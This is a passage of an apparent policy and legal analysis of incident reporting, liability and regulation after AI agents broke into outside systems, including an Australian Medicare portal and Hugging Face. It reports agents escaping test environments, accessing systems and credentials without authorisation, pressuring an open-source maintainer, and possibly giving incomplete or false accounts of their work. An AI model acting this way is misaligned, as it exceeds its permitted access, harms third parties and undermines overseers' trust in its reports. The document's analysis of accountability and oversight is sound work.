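| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
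| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The portal therefore stayed online for 88 days after the agent broke in. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know about the breach. For at least 29 days it knew but had not told the agency, which then took more than five days to act on the email.

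### When the duty to notify starts

Australian privacy law offers one possible deadline. It gives an organisation 30 days to assess whether a suspected data breach is serious enough to report. If the same rule had covered break-ins by AI agents, and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI's email would have arrived with a day to spare. (Services Australia has often missed this deadline itself. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that it processed only 27% of its confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025.)

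Thirty days seems far too long when others can still exploit the weakness that let an agent in. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness and now take about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave a parliamentary inquiry the same reason on 6 October, but said the company had learned that it is better to notify people even when it has only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him calling the response "not good enough".

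The email supports his change of mind. Sent after at least four weeks of checking, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister then repeated this, but OpenAI's public account of 28 September said that the model had retrieved some. So the checking delayed the warning without making it accurate. A provisional notice in August, with corrections later, would have served the agency better, because it first needed to know which site was vulnerable.

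Early notice also has a drawback, because security staff would have trouble finding the serious cases if every operator reported every odd request. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. A reasonable trigger for notice would be evidence that an agent got past an access control, or read or changed something that wasn't public, even if the operator hadn't yet established harm. Under this test, OpenAI should have notified Services Australia by 12 August at the latest, but it could have reported the failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare in a periodic summary.

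A duty to report that starts only when an operator knows of a breach also rewards operators for not looking. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face incident. A company that skipped such a review would have had nothing to report, and a rule that punished only late reports would not have penalized it. It would make more sense for the reporting period to start when a reasonably careful operator would have noticed the breach, which in practice means requiring operators to check.

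### Whom the operator must tell

The owner of the system should be told first, because the owner can fix the vulnerability. OpenAI emailed the owner, but at an inbox for security tips from the public that was checked daily, and the email went unread for almost 36 hours. Albanese called this way of notifying the government unacceptable. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports a similar complaint from assistant minister Andrew Charlton, who said reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place.

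The criticism is fair, but the government was too lenient with itself. An inbox for reports of security weaknesses is a plausible place to report one. The agency then rated the incident "low" in impact, and nine days passed between the email and the call to the prime minister's office, a delay that no deadline for OpenAI would have shortened.

OpenAI's agents had been active on several government websites. Each agency could see only the activity on its own site, so only OpenAI could see the whole pattern. Notifying a national cyber security authority would have helped by revealing that pattern, as well as by saving time.

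It is harder to say whether the public is owed a notice, and how soon. On 18 September, the agency's security chief texted that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Silence would have made sense while the vulnerable portal was online, but the agency had taken it offline three days earlier. The main remaining reason seems to have been that officials wanted to be ready for questions. If the agent had taken personal records, the people in them would have needed to know even sooner, since only they could watch for misuse of their details.

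The wholesaler should tell her supplier about the login as soon as she finds it in the log, without waiting to work out why it happened.

### What the operator has to log

Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. When a breach would otherwise go unnoticed, the operator's logs are the only record that an outsider has been affected, so a duty to notify depends on the quality of those logs.

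OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, with its own AI models doing much of the reading on around 7,000 dedicated chips. Part of the cost is due to the volume of data, but part is probably because nobody had organised the records to show which outsiders the agents reached.

To answer it, an operator needs to record for each run

- the version of the model, its task and any safeguards that were off;
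- every outside system the agent contacted, when, and from what address;
- any refusal it met and any credential it used;
- whatever it read, changed or left behind.

The network should record an agent's contacts with outside systems, because the agent's own account of its work can be incomplete or false. The victim needs the addresses and times of those contacts to match against its own logs. Services Australia's staff spent days checking whether the agent had done only what OpenAI's email described.

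The operator also has to keep the records long enough. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost those of the Medicare run before OpenAI noticed it. The logs also need protection, since they may contain the files and credentials that the agent took.

With such an index, OpenAI could have checked every day for agents that kept trying a website after it had refused them. Kwon told the inquiry that new monitoring lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Stopping training at that point would help outsiders more than a prompt apology would.

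### What Australia has concluded

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. The recommendation on reporting commits it only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

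The parliamentary committee then published its final report, with 46 recommendations that do not bind the government. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises them. The committee wants clear reporting deadlines and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. It also wants to stop regulators from using a company's mandatory incident disclosures to penalise it, although they could still investigate independently.

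Without this protection, a company that expects a fine for confessing has a reason to keep quiet. But the protection could be too broad. In the Medicare case the victim had noticed nothing, so a regulator that could not use OpenAI's report might have had little other evidence. Protecting only reports that arrive on time would keep most of the incentive and still penalize a company that waits a month to report what it knows. HeadTopics reports that the government is considering something similar.

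No one has tested whether OpenAI broke existing law. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but also that the federal police never investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. The review asked officials to consider a new offence that would apply when a model does harm and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The obvious difficulty with applying ordinary hacking laws to OpenAI is showing that someone at the company meant the model to enter a government website. A prosecutor would presumably not have to show that under the new offence.

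The government's own part has had less scrutiny. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported Albanese's promise that investigators would ask why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Services Australia helped carry out the rapid review. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so the public has not seen any explanation it gave for the failure.

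### When one company supplies the model and another the test

OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Services Australia and Hugging Face cases. Responsibility is less clear when someone else tests a developer's model. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google have entered real companies' systems during evaluations involving Irregular, a contractor that tests what AI models can do in cybersecurity.

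Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks* says Anthropic's model reached the internet from a partner's evaluation environment and compromised three organisations. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", reported that three models were involved and that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April. The Ukrainian news site BZH reported that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in a test in May. BZH describes this as the first known case of its kind, though the April date suggests that Anthropic's incidents began earlier.

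Calling an evaluation misconfigured puts the blame on whoever set it up. A misconfiguration explains how an agent could reach a real company, but not why the agent attacked it. If the agent's instructions said that everything within reach was a target, it did as it was told, and the fault lies with the people who wrote the instructions and left the connection open. If it recognised a real company and carried on, its training is also part of the cause, and the developer bears more responsibility. A developer would prefer the first explanation and a contractor the second, so outsiders would need the records of the runs to judge which is right.

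Models from three developers did this in tests involving one contractor, so the test environments may have mattered more than the training of any one model. The evidence for this is weak, however, because OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that OpenAI had built itself.

A sensible division would follow what each company can control.

| Decision | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| Which of the model's safeguards to switch off | The developer |
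| Which systems the agent can reach | The company that builds the test environment |
| What the agent is told about its targets | Whoever writes the instructions |
| Watching the run and stopping it | Whoever the two companies name before it starts |
| Telling outsiders | Both, until one of them has done it |

A divided arrangement is most likely to fail in the fourth row, because each company can assume that the other is watching. A contractor that runs the test is an operator, even if it didn't train the model. But the developer usually knows the model better, so before handing over a version with its safeguards off, it should check that the contractor can contain that version.

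Under English law, an outsider who suffers the same damage through two companies' carelessness can generally recover the whole loss from either, and the two can then argue about their shares. Their contract may settle that argument, but it can't take away the victim's claim. A company is not normally vicariously liable for an independent contractor's negligence, so the victim would have to show that the developer was careless too, for example by failing to make that check.

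The offence Australia is considering fits these cases badly. The review's wording would apply it to a company responsible for *developing* a harmful model. It might not cover a contractor that mistakenly connected someone else's model to the internet, even though the contractor could have prevented the harm most easily. Placing a duty on whoever runs the model, as well as on the developer, would address this.

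When a contractor works for several developers, all of them also need to be notified of an incident. If anyone had noticed the earliest of Anthropic's incidents when it happened, warning the contractor's other clients might have prevented some of the later ones. The companies whose systems were entered could not have given that warning, because they had no way of knowing who else was using the same test.

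### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Public bodies that test AI models face the same problem. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models, carried out 122 runs with internet access on and some safeguards off. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. In one case, an agent pressured the maintainer of an open-source project who, like Scott Shambaugh, was not a willing participant.

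Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. The figure is rough even for these exact conditions, because a sample this size is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give a worse estimate. An agent that has overstepped once may be more likely to do so again in the same run, so the actions can't be treated as independent.

The larger problem is that an ordinary user doesn't work under these conditions. Suppose that a share *s* of ordinary runs resembles the test. Then

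ordinary rate = *s* × (rate in the test) + (1 − *s*) × (rate in all other runs).

If one ordinary run in 200 resembles the test and agents never overstep in the rest, they overstep in about 0.04% of all ordinary runs, or 1 in 2,400. If they overstep in 0.1% of the rest, the overall rate is about 0.14%, or 1 in 700, and most of those cases come from situations the test did not cover. The test supplies only one of the three numbers used in this calculation, the rate at which agents overstep in runs that resemble it.

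Ordinary use may not be safer than tests and research runs. Safeguards and a closed network should lower the rate of such incidents, but users also leave agents running for longer, give them real credentials and may never read the logs. Rerunning the same tasks with the safeguards on would show how much difference they make.

The figure is more useful to whoever plans the next test. If about one run in twelve leads to an unsanctioned action under these conditions, the chance that another 122 runs pass without one is about 1 in 34,000, assuming the runs are independent. Nobody who repeats the test after such a result could call an unsanctioned action an unforeseeable accident.

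The institute was the operator because it ran the agents with internet access. Its public purpose matters, since governments need to know what these models do when they can reach real people, and a simulation may not show this. But the maintainer was put to trouble and got none of that benefit. Universities normally require researchers to get approval from an ethics committee, and consent where possible, before they experiment on people. An agent with a live connection can make a stranger a research subject even though nobody decided to study them.

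It would be reasonable to ask evaluators to use a simulated internet unless the test needs a live one, and to have a person approve any message to a stranger before the agent sends it. Requiring approval would spoil a test of whether agents pester people. For that test, evaluators could recruit maintainers who agree to take part, though the test would be somewhat less realistic.

Australia's committee suggests that AI companies training their models abroad could meet its requirements for independent evaluation through the international network of AI safety institutes, which includes the British institute. These institutes would then run more tests on more powerful models, sometimes with safeguards off. If a duty to notify covered only AI companies, it would not apply to the evaluators, and the next maintainer might have to find out alone who had sent the agent.

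## Lawsuits and bills over break-ins by AI agents

A victim that knows whose agent broke in can sue the operator or ask prosecutors to act. In the United States, the obvious law to use is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Congress wrote it in 1986 to deal with people who break into computers on purpose. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only a week after it ended.

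### What an operator has to have known

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what a victim must prove in the usual civil claim. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or gone beyond its authorised access, and obtained information that way. The computer must be "protected", as almost anything connected to the internet is, and the victim must have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

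Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeping agent enters her supplier's billing system without permission and downloads an invoice. The supplier spends $6,000 finding out what the agent did, which is a large enough loss for a lawsuit. But the wholesaler was asleep, and she had only asked the agent to match her payments.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed computers he had not meant to harm. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter those computers, and the law did not require that he also meant to damage them. OpenAI's case differs because the company did not mean its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

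*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, distinguishes three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the agent is a hacking tool like any other. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent known to be good at hacking, a court might ask whether running it amounted to knowing participation. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have anticipated, criminal intent is much harder to prove, unless the operator ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls.

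OpenAI had done both before the break-in, but that may still not be enough. A defendant can satisfy a knowledge requirement through "willful blindness", but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that this means believing a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it, so recklessness is not enough. OpenAI's failure to monitor its research runs looks more like neglect than deliberate avoidance, and the warnings its staff saw were about agents getting onto the internet, not about a break-in at another company.

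As of July, no court had considered criminal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for hacking that an AI agent did by itself, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A White House order in June told the Justice Department to prioritize AI-enabled intrusions, but it did not change what prosecutors have to prove.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A CFAA claim must also identify who accessed the computer. In August 2026, a federal appeals court had to decide this in a case involving an AI shopping agent.

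Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out, and the Assistant did not identify itself as an agent. In March, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, ruling that the customer's permission did not replace Amazon's. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, lifted that order.

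The court's reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. The Assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for navigating the site. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using an agent to shop.

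The judges found only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA and a similar California law. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for customers, since Amazon might have a claim against them instead if they did the accessing. The court noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its users. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse and displayed a notice that using an unauthorised agent broke conditions its customers had accepted, according to The Next Web's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

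On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. A district judge has since dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026).

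It remains unsettled what happens when an agent acts without anyone's instruction. The court could attribute the visits to the Amazon customers who had asked for them, but nobody asked OpenAI's agents to visit Hugging Face. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* suggests that a court might decide differently if the agent had no specific instruction from a user, or if the provider's own systems connected directly to the other company's. OpenAI was running its own agents on its own computers, with no customer involved, so a court could well find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face.

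A court would still have to find that OpenAI did so intentionally. If the agent is not a person and no person meant it to break in, perhaps nobody has violated the CFAA, even though a break-in plainly happened. The ruling also poses a slight problem for the wholesaler. She was the user, so the login to the supplier's system would more naturally count as hers than the vendor's, and her main defence would be that she never intended it.

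### The defence that California has removed

California bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI agent acted by itself. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316, took effect in January 2026. It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it applies to both developers and operators. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, "the defendant may not assert, that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

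The section still lets a defendant raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. In a California court, the wholesaler could argue that a thief using the same password that week had caused the supplier's loss, or that a careful operator would not have expected to have a supplier's password in her mailbox. She could also point out that the supplier's own employee had emailed it to her.

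The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". How narrow it is will depend on the courts, because the section bars the defense that "the agent did it by itself" but permits the defense that "nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do", and both can describe the same event. A court could distinguish them by asking only what the defendant knew and could have done, and treating the agent's independence as no excuse in itself.

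The section does not give victims a new claim. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of "ordinary care or skill", and a plaintiff relying on that rule must still prove the lack of care.

### LASST's suit over Hugging Face

Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action, and Nvidia agreed in September to buy it. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), then decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review. LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September.

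LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's own hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. That law lets the owners of the computers sue. LASST knows of no break-in at its own, so it is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge a business practice that breaks another law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*, reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without authorisation. It does not ask for damages. OpenAI called the incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

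LASST must first show that it can sue, because the Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but that association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy that affected its own members. LASST's connection to Hugging Face looks weaker.

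The harder problem for LASST is the word "knowingly" in California's hacking law, which applies to someone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or knowingly causes the access. "Causes" fits OpenAI quite well, because it started the agents. In its complaint, LASST cites Assembly Bill 316 and declares that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". But if knowledge is part of what LASST has to prove, OpenAI can deny that it knew, without blaming the agents.

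The argument applies better to future break-ins. OpenAI now knows what such agents can do, so if it ran another test with the same weaknesses and a break-in resulted, it would be much harder to call that break-in unknowing. When LASST filed the suit, no court had tested its allegations, including its claim that OpenAI's agents are likely to break out again.

### Florida's request for an injunction

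Florida was already suing OpenAI when the break-ins came to light. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June under a state law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, his office alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, even to children, while concealing serious risks. The state asked for damages and an end to the practices.

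On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction and added the break-ins to his argument. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* describes the filing as a new suit, but *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) describes it as part of the June case. The motion cites the attacks on Hugging Face, on RubyGems (which distributes code for the Ruby programming language) and on an Australian government website. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, "all without the Defendants' knowledge".

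That last phrase would help OpenAI in a hacking case, but it helps Florida in a consumer protection case, because a company that does not know what its agents are doing has less basis for telling customers that its products are safe.

Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state and from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party. A Florida court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win, would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and has the public interest on its side. The request about minors follows from the June complaint, but the ban on development is harder to connect to it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on sale anywhere, so a customer could hardly have relied on OpenAI's advertising to buy it.

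In October, OpenAI responded to a group of state lawsuits over ChatGPT, saying it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model. That does not answer the allegations about break-ins. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reported Florida's motion on the day the state filed it, before the court had ruled on any of it.

### California's complaint

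On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the broadest of the three suits over break-ins. It names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. The suit claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about its safeguards and letting agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people.

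California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive in pursuit of a task, but removed their safeguards for testing and used a test environment with exploitable flaws. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He adds that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

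The general warnings are weak evidence that the attack was foreseeable. Most companies that work with dangerous technology could have written something similar, and it would be a pity if doing so made them liable. The signs in the weeks before the attack are much better evidence, especially the alert of 27 June, which OpenAI's own report confirms. The company let the run continue, and from then on a break-in somewhere was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted that the target would be Hugging Face. Foreseeability matters because it is one of the issues that section 1714.46 still lets a defendant dispute.

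The complaint also relies on OpenAI's alleged admission of more than 80 losses of control. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that reached the internet but did nothing there might count as a loss of control.

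When OpenAI learned of these cases matters more than how many there were. If it knew of many before July, they would strongly support the argument that it should have expected the attack. If it found most of them in its later review, they are weaker evidence of what it knew in July, though the state could reply that a careful operator would have looked sooner. Either way, they support an injunction because they suggest that the problem was more than a single accident.

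The nuisance claim avoids the difficulty over intent. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order for three companies to pay for removing lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for use there knowing it was hazardous, whether or not they intended to poison anyone. California could similarly try to show that OpenAI knowingly created a hazard. But the lead was already in people's houses, whereas much of the harm California describes, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids, has not happened. The state argues that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

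It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. OpenAI has put the cost of searching its own logs at more than that a day. The penalties would matter only if the court counted violations differently, such as by the number of people who saw a misleading statement. The orders to change practices and give up profits are a more serious threat.

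OpenAI objects that other labs have the same problem, and also says it has responded openly. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson describing "an extensive and transparent effort" that includes detailed technical and independent reports. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. The fact that other labs share the problem is a weak defence for a company that had its own warnings, though it is a fair argument for rules that cover those labs too. As of November, no court had ruled on either side's claim about OpenAI's openness.

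### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Congress could address the problem of intent directly. In early October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which sets separate tests for operators and developers. According to the technology news site MeriTalk, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators or developers.

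An operator's liability would no longer require anyone to intend the break-in, but it is less clear whose recklessness counts. Courts have not recognised any sense in which a program can consciously disregard a risk, so the sensible reading is that the operator must have been reckless in running it. On that reading, the wholesaler would probably not be liable, because she had no idea that her agent might use a stray password. OpenAI would find it much harder to defend its decision to restart the test on 7 July.

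The legal test for developers is closer to negligence, since "had reason to know" covers a developer that should have known. It therefore avoids rewarding a company for not testing its models for hacking ability. But the penalties include prison, and "reasonable safeguards" is a vague standard for a criminal law in a field with no agreed safeguards. It is also unclear how the standard applies to tests like OpenAI's, in which the developer removes a model's safeguards on purpose. A court could treat a secure test environment as a safeguard, which would rightly emphasize containment.

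The bill still has to pass both houses and go to President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Who should bear the risk that care cannot remove

All of these tests leave some victims without compensation. If an agent breaks into somebody's system even though its operator took reasonable care, the victim bears the loss under negligence, while strict liability would make the operator pay for it.

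Suppose an agent's nightly run puts outsiders at risk, and the agent's operator can choose among three levels of precaution.

| Precautions | Cost to the operator per run | Average harm to outsiders per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Sandbox and limited credentials | $2 | $6 | $8 |
| The same, with a person watching | $30 | $4 | $34 |

American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. By this test, a careful operator would use the sandbox, which costs $2 and prevents $14 of harm, but could do without the person watching, who would cost another $28 and prevent only $2 more harm.

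Strict liability leads to the same precautions as negligence, because an operator that has to pay for all the harm will also choose the sandbox, which has the lowest total cost at $8. The two rules differ in who pays the remaining $6 and in how often the operator runs the agent. If a run is worth $5 to the operator, it is profitable under negligence, where the operator pays only $2, even though the total cost to everyone is $8. Under strict liability the operator would not start the run, because it would have to pay the full $8.

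The economist Steven Shavell made the general version of this argument in 1980. It applies well to agents, because a company can start thousands of them at little cost. A court can judge whether a sandbox was adequate, but it is much less likely to decide that OpenAI should have run 1,000 agents that week instead of 10,000.

Strict liability also means the victim doesn't have to prove that the operator was careless, which is hard to prove when most of the evidence is in the operator's logs. Hugging Face, for example, could see what the agents did on its servers, but not who at OpenAI had received an alert two weeks earlier.

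The case for negligence is partly about fairness. Paying for an accident that no reasonable person would have prevented can feel like a punishment for bad luck, and most people accept some risk from their neighbours' ordinary activities because they impose similar risks in return. Victims can take precautions too. The supplier could have required a second step at login, and it would have less reason to do so if somebody else always paid. (This second point is easy to meet, by reducing compensation when the victim was careless.)

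American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which few people engage in and which remain highly risky even with reasonable care. Testing hacking agents with their safeguards off somewhat resembles these activities. But the doctrine concerns physical harm, and stolen credentials fit it poorly, so a legislature would probably have to extend it to cover such tests.

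Critics object that strict liability would deter useful deployment. The usual reply is that it deters only runs that are not worth their full cost, like the $5 run above. This holds if the operator receives most of the benefit. It is less convincing for safety tests, because they protect the public in ways that OpenAI cannot charge for, so strict liability could lead a developer to run fewer of them than would be best for everyone. Even so, it would be strange to solve this by making whichever company the agents happen to attack pay for the damage. A government that wants more testing can require it or help pay for it.

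On balance, strict liability seems right for companies that run agents with hacking ability and reduced safeguards, since they choose the risk and know the most about it. It is harder to defend for the wholesaler. She controls little of her agent's behaviour, and the agent's vendor or developer could reduce the risk more cheaply.

Strict liability achieves little if the operator cannot pay, and many hobbyists would be unable to, as would any company after a large enough disaster. Some scholars therefore want to make insurance compulsory. In 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed requiring developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. The same year, Cristian Trout proposed copying the American rules for nuclear power, under which operators must buy insurance up to a limit and contribute to a common pool for damage beyond it. He would make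 developers strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap.

Insurers could also improve safety beforehand by charging less for agents that run in a sandbox or refusing to cover agents without logs. But to set a price, they need to know how often agents cause harm. If an agent has completed 300 clean runs and a failure would cost $100,000, the fair premium could be anything from almost nothing to about $1,000 a run. Many losses could also occur at once, because thousands of customers may use the same model and receive the same faulty update on the same day. A common pool would help only if the insurers and developers did not all rely on the same model.

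Laws that require proof of intent can also make it harder for victims to collect insurance money. California bars insurers from paying for losses that the insured caused wilfully, so a victim who proved that an operator meant its agent to break in could win the case but lose the insurance money. A victim who had to prove only that the agent did the damage could still collect.

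## Rules that assign responsibility in advance: Britain, the European Union and Singapore

In every lawsuit over the break-ins, the parties must first argue about who should be held responsible for what the agents did. A legislature can decide this before any harm occurs, as Britain has done for self-driving cars.

### Britain's self-driving cars

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* transfers responsibility for how a self-driving car drives from the person in it to a named company, but only if the government has authorised the car to drive itself. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot cannot qualify, because a car does not travel "autonomously" under the Act if somebody has to monitor it and be ready to step in.

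To be authorised, a car must pass the "self-driving test". Its designers must intend it to drive itself, and it must be able to do so safely and legally in specified places and conditions, so the same car could pass for motorways and fail for city centres. It counts as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. The government sets the safety standard in a statement of principles, which it must write so that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

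This is harder than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are tired or distracted. Proving it statistically before release would take even more than the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But the Act only requires the transport secretary to form the opinion that a car passes, not statistical proof. The government published a draft of the principles in June in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a public consultation. The trade association techUK, in its response *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, welcomes the decision to base the ten principles on driving behaviour and leave out numerical targets.

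An authorisation is therefore an official's judgement, which later evidence can overturn. Clinch and Chamberlayne write in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the government will also use the principles to assess each year how self-driving cars perform. They point out that the draft does not expressly cover resistance to cyberattack.

The company that takes over responsibility is the "authorised self-driving entity". It has to keep the car up to the standard, and it must be competent, financially sound and of good reputation. Its name appears in a public register. Scott Shambaugh had no such register to consult when an anonymous person's agent attacked him, and nothing guaranteed that the person could have paid him. The government can suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected problem, and can withdraw the authorisation after a single traffic offence by the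 car.

When a car carries nobody who could take over, a licensed company must oversee the journey and respond to problems. The Act calls this company an operator, in much the same sense as this report. Anyone who uses a car with neither a driver nor this oversight can face two years in prison, or a life sentence if the car kills someone. A person who could not reasonably have known that the oversight was missing has a defence.

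### The immunity and the handover

When an authorised car drives itself, the person sitting where she could take control is the "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she commits no offence, such as speeding or dangerous driving, through the way the car drives. This immunity covers only criminal law. Under a separate 2018 statute, an injured person can claim from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

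The user-in-charge must still be fit and qualified to drive. She answers for unpaid tolls, for leaving the car illegally parked, and for setting off in a car in an obviously dangerous condition. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside the places and conditions it is authorised for. She keeps the immunity if the government has withdrawn the authorisation and she could not reasonably have known.

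The car can hand control back by issuing a "transition demand", which gives her a set period to take over. The rules for authorised cars must aim to ensure that anyone who may legally be in charge, including disabled people, can notice the demand and has enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and signal again when time runs out. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact, like the one the Tempe test driver got, would not meet these requirements.

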